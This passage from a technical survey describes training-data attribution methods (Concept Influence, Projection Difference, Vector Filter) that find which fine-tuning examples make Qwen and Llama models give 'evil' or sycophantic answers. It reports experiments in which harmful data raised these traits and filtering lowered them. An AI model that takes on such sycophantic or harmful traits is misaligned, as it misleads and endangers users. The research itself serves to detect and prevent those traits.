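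$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a_\ell(x_t)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

As before, the score passes through a parameter shift, and Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC for the inverse Hessian.

They also derive two cheaper scores by leaving things out. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves a product that still contains a matrix $M$, which describes how a parameter shift caused by the training example affects the query's activations. Replacing $M$ with the identity too leaves only $v\cdot\nabla_{a_\ell}L(z)$. *Projection Difference* then substitutes a difference in activations for this gradient:

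$$v\cdot\big[a_\ell(x,y)-a_\ell(x,y')\big],$$

where $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the answer that the model itself would give. *Vector Filter* drops the second term and uses just $v\cdot a_\ell(x,y)$. Neither score uses a gradient or a parameter shift. Since $M$ contained the entire connection through the parameters, the derivation is a loose justification, and the case for the cheaper scores rests on experiments.

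Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves consisted of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate how "evil" the new model's answers were.

Concept Influence changed the rating most predictably on all four datasets. The scores that need less computation beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable on arithmetic, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The ranking of the methods also varied with the trait and the model. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the methods that used a trait direction beat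 ordinary influence functions for both traits.

In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 and its "evil" rating was 0.8. Vector Filter had the best overall results in this test and was the fastest, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 examples. Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

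The gradient-based scores in these experiments used only the self-attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Kowal and colleagues found that these layers performed about as well as the feed-forward layers, or a mixture of the two, and used much less memory. Scores from only every fifth or sixth layer mostly had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from all of them, though the correlation fell to 0.6–0.7 for medical advice and arithmetic.

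All these results concern a trait averaged over many answers. The gradient methods computed their scores from the five answers that showed the trait most strongly, but the researchers didn't test whether removing the selected examples changed those five answers.

### Retraining tests of explainers that leave the parameters alone

RepSim, Vector Filter and Projection Difference show that a score does not have to estimate a parameter shift to select data that changes a retrained model's behaviour. Kachler and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ivison and colleagues (2025), who found that a method based on activations could choose better fine-tuning data than influence-based selection at larger scales. In each case, the outcome measured was a broad behaviour or accuracy on a whole task.

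There is less evidence for single predictions. In Yeh and colleagues' deletion tests, the word-overlap score, which needs no parameter gradients, beat last-layer TracIn but not TracIn-WE.

HD-Explain's selections appear not to have been tested by retraining. A suitable test would train several networks with and without the images that HD-Explain ranks highest for a query, then compare the change in the query's prediction with the change from removing the same number of nearest neighbours. If the two changes were equal, the Stein kernel would be no better than a plain search for similar images at finding the ones that affect the prediction.
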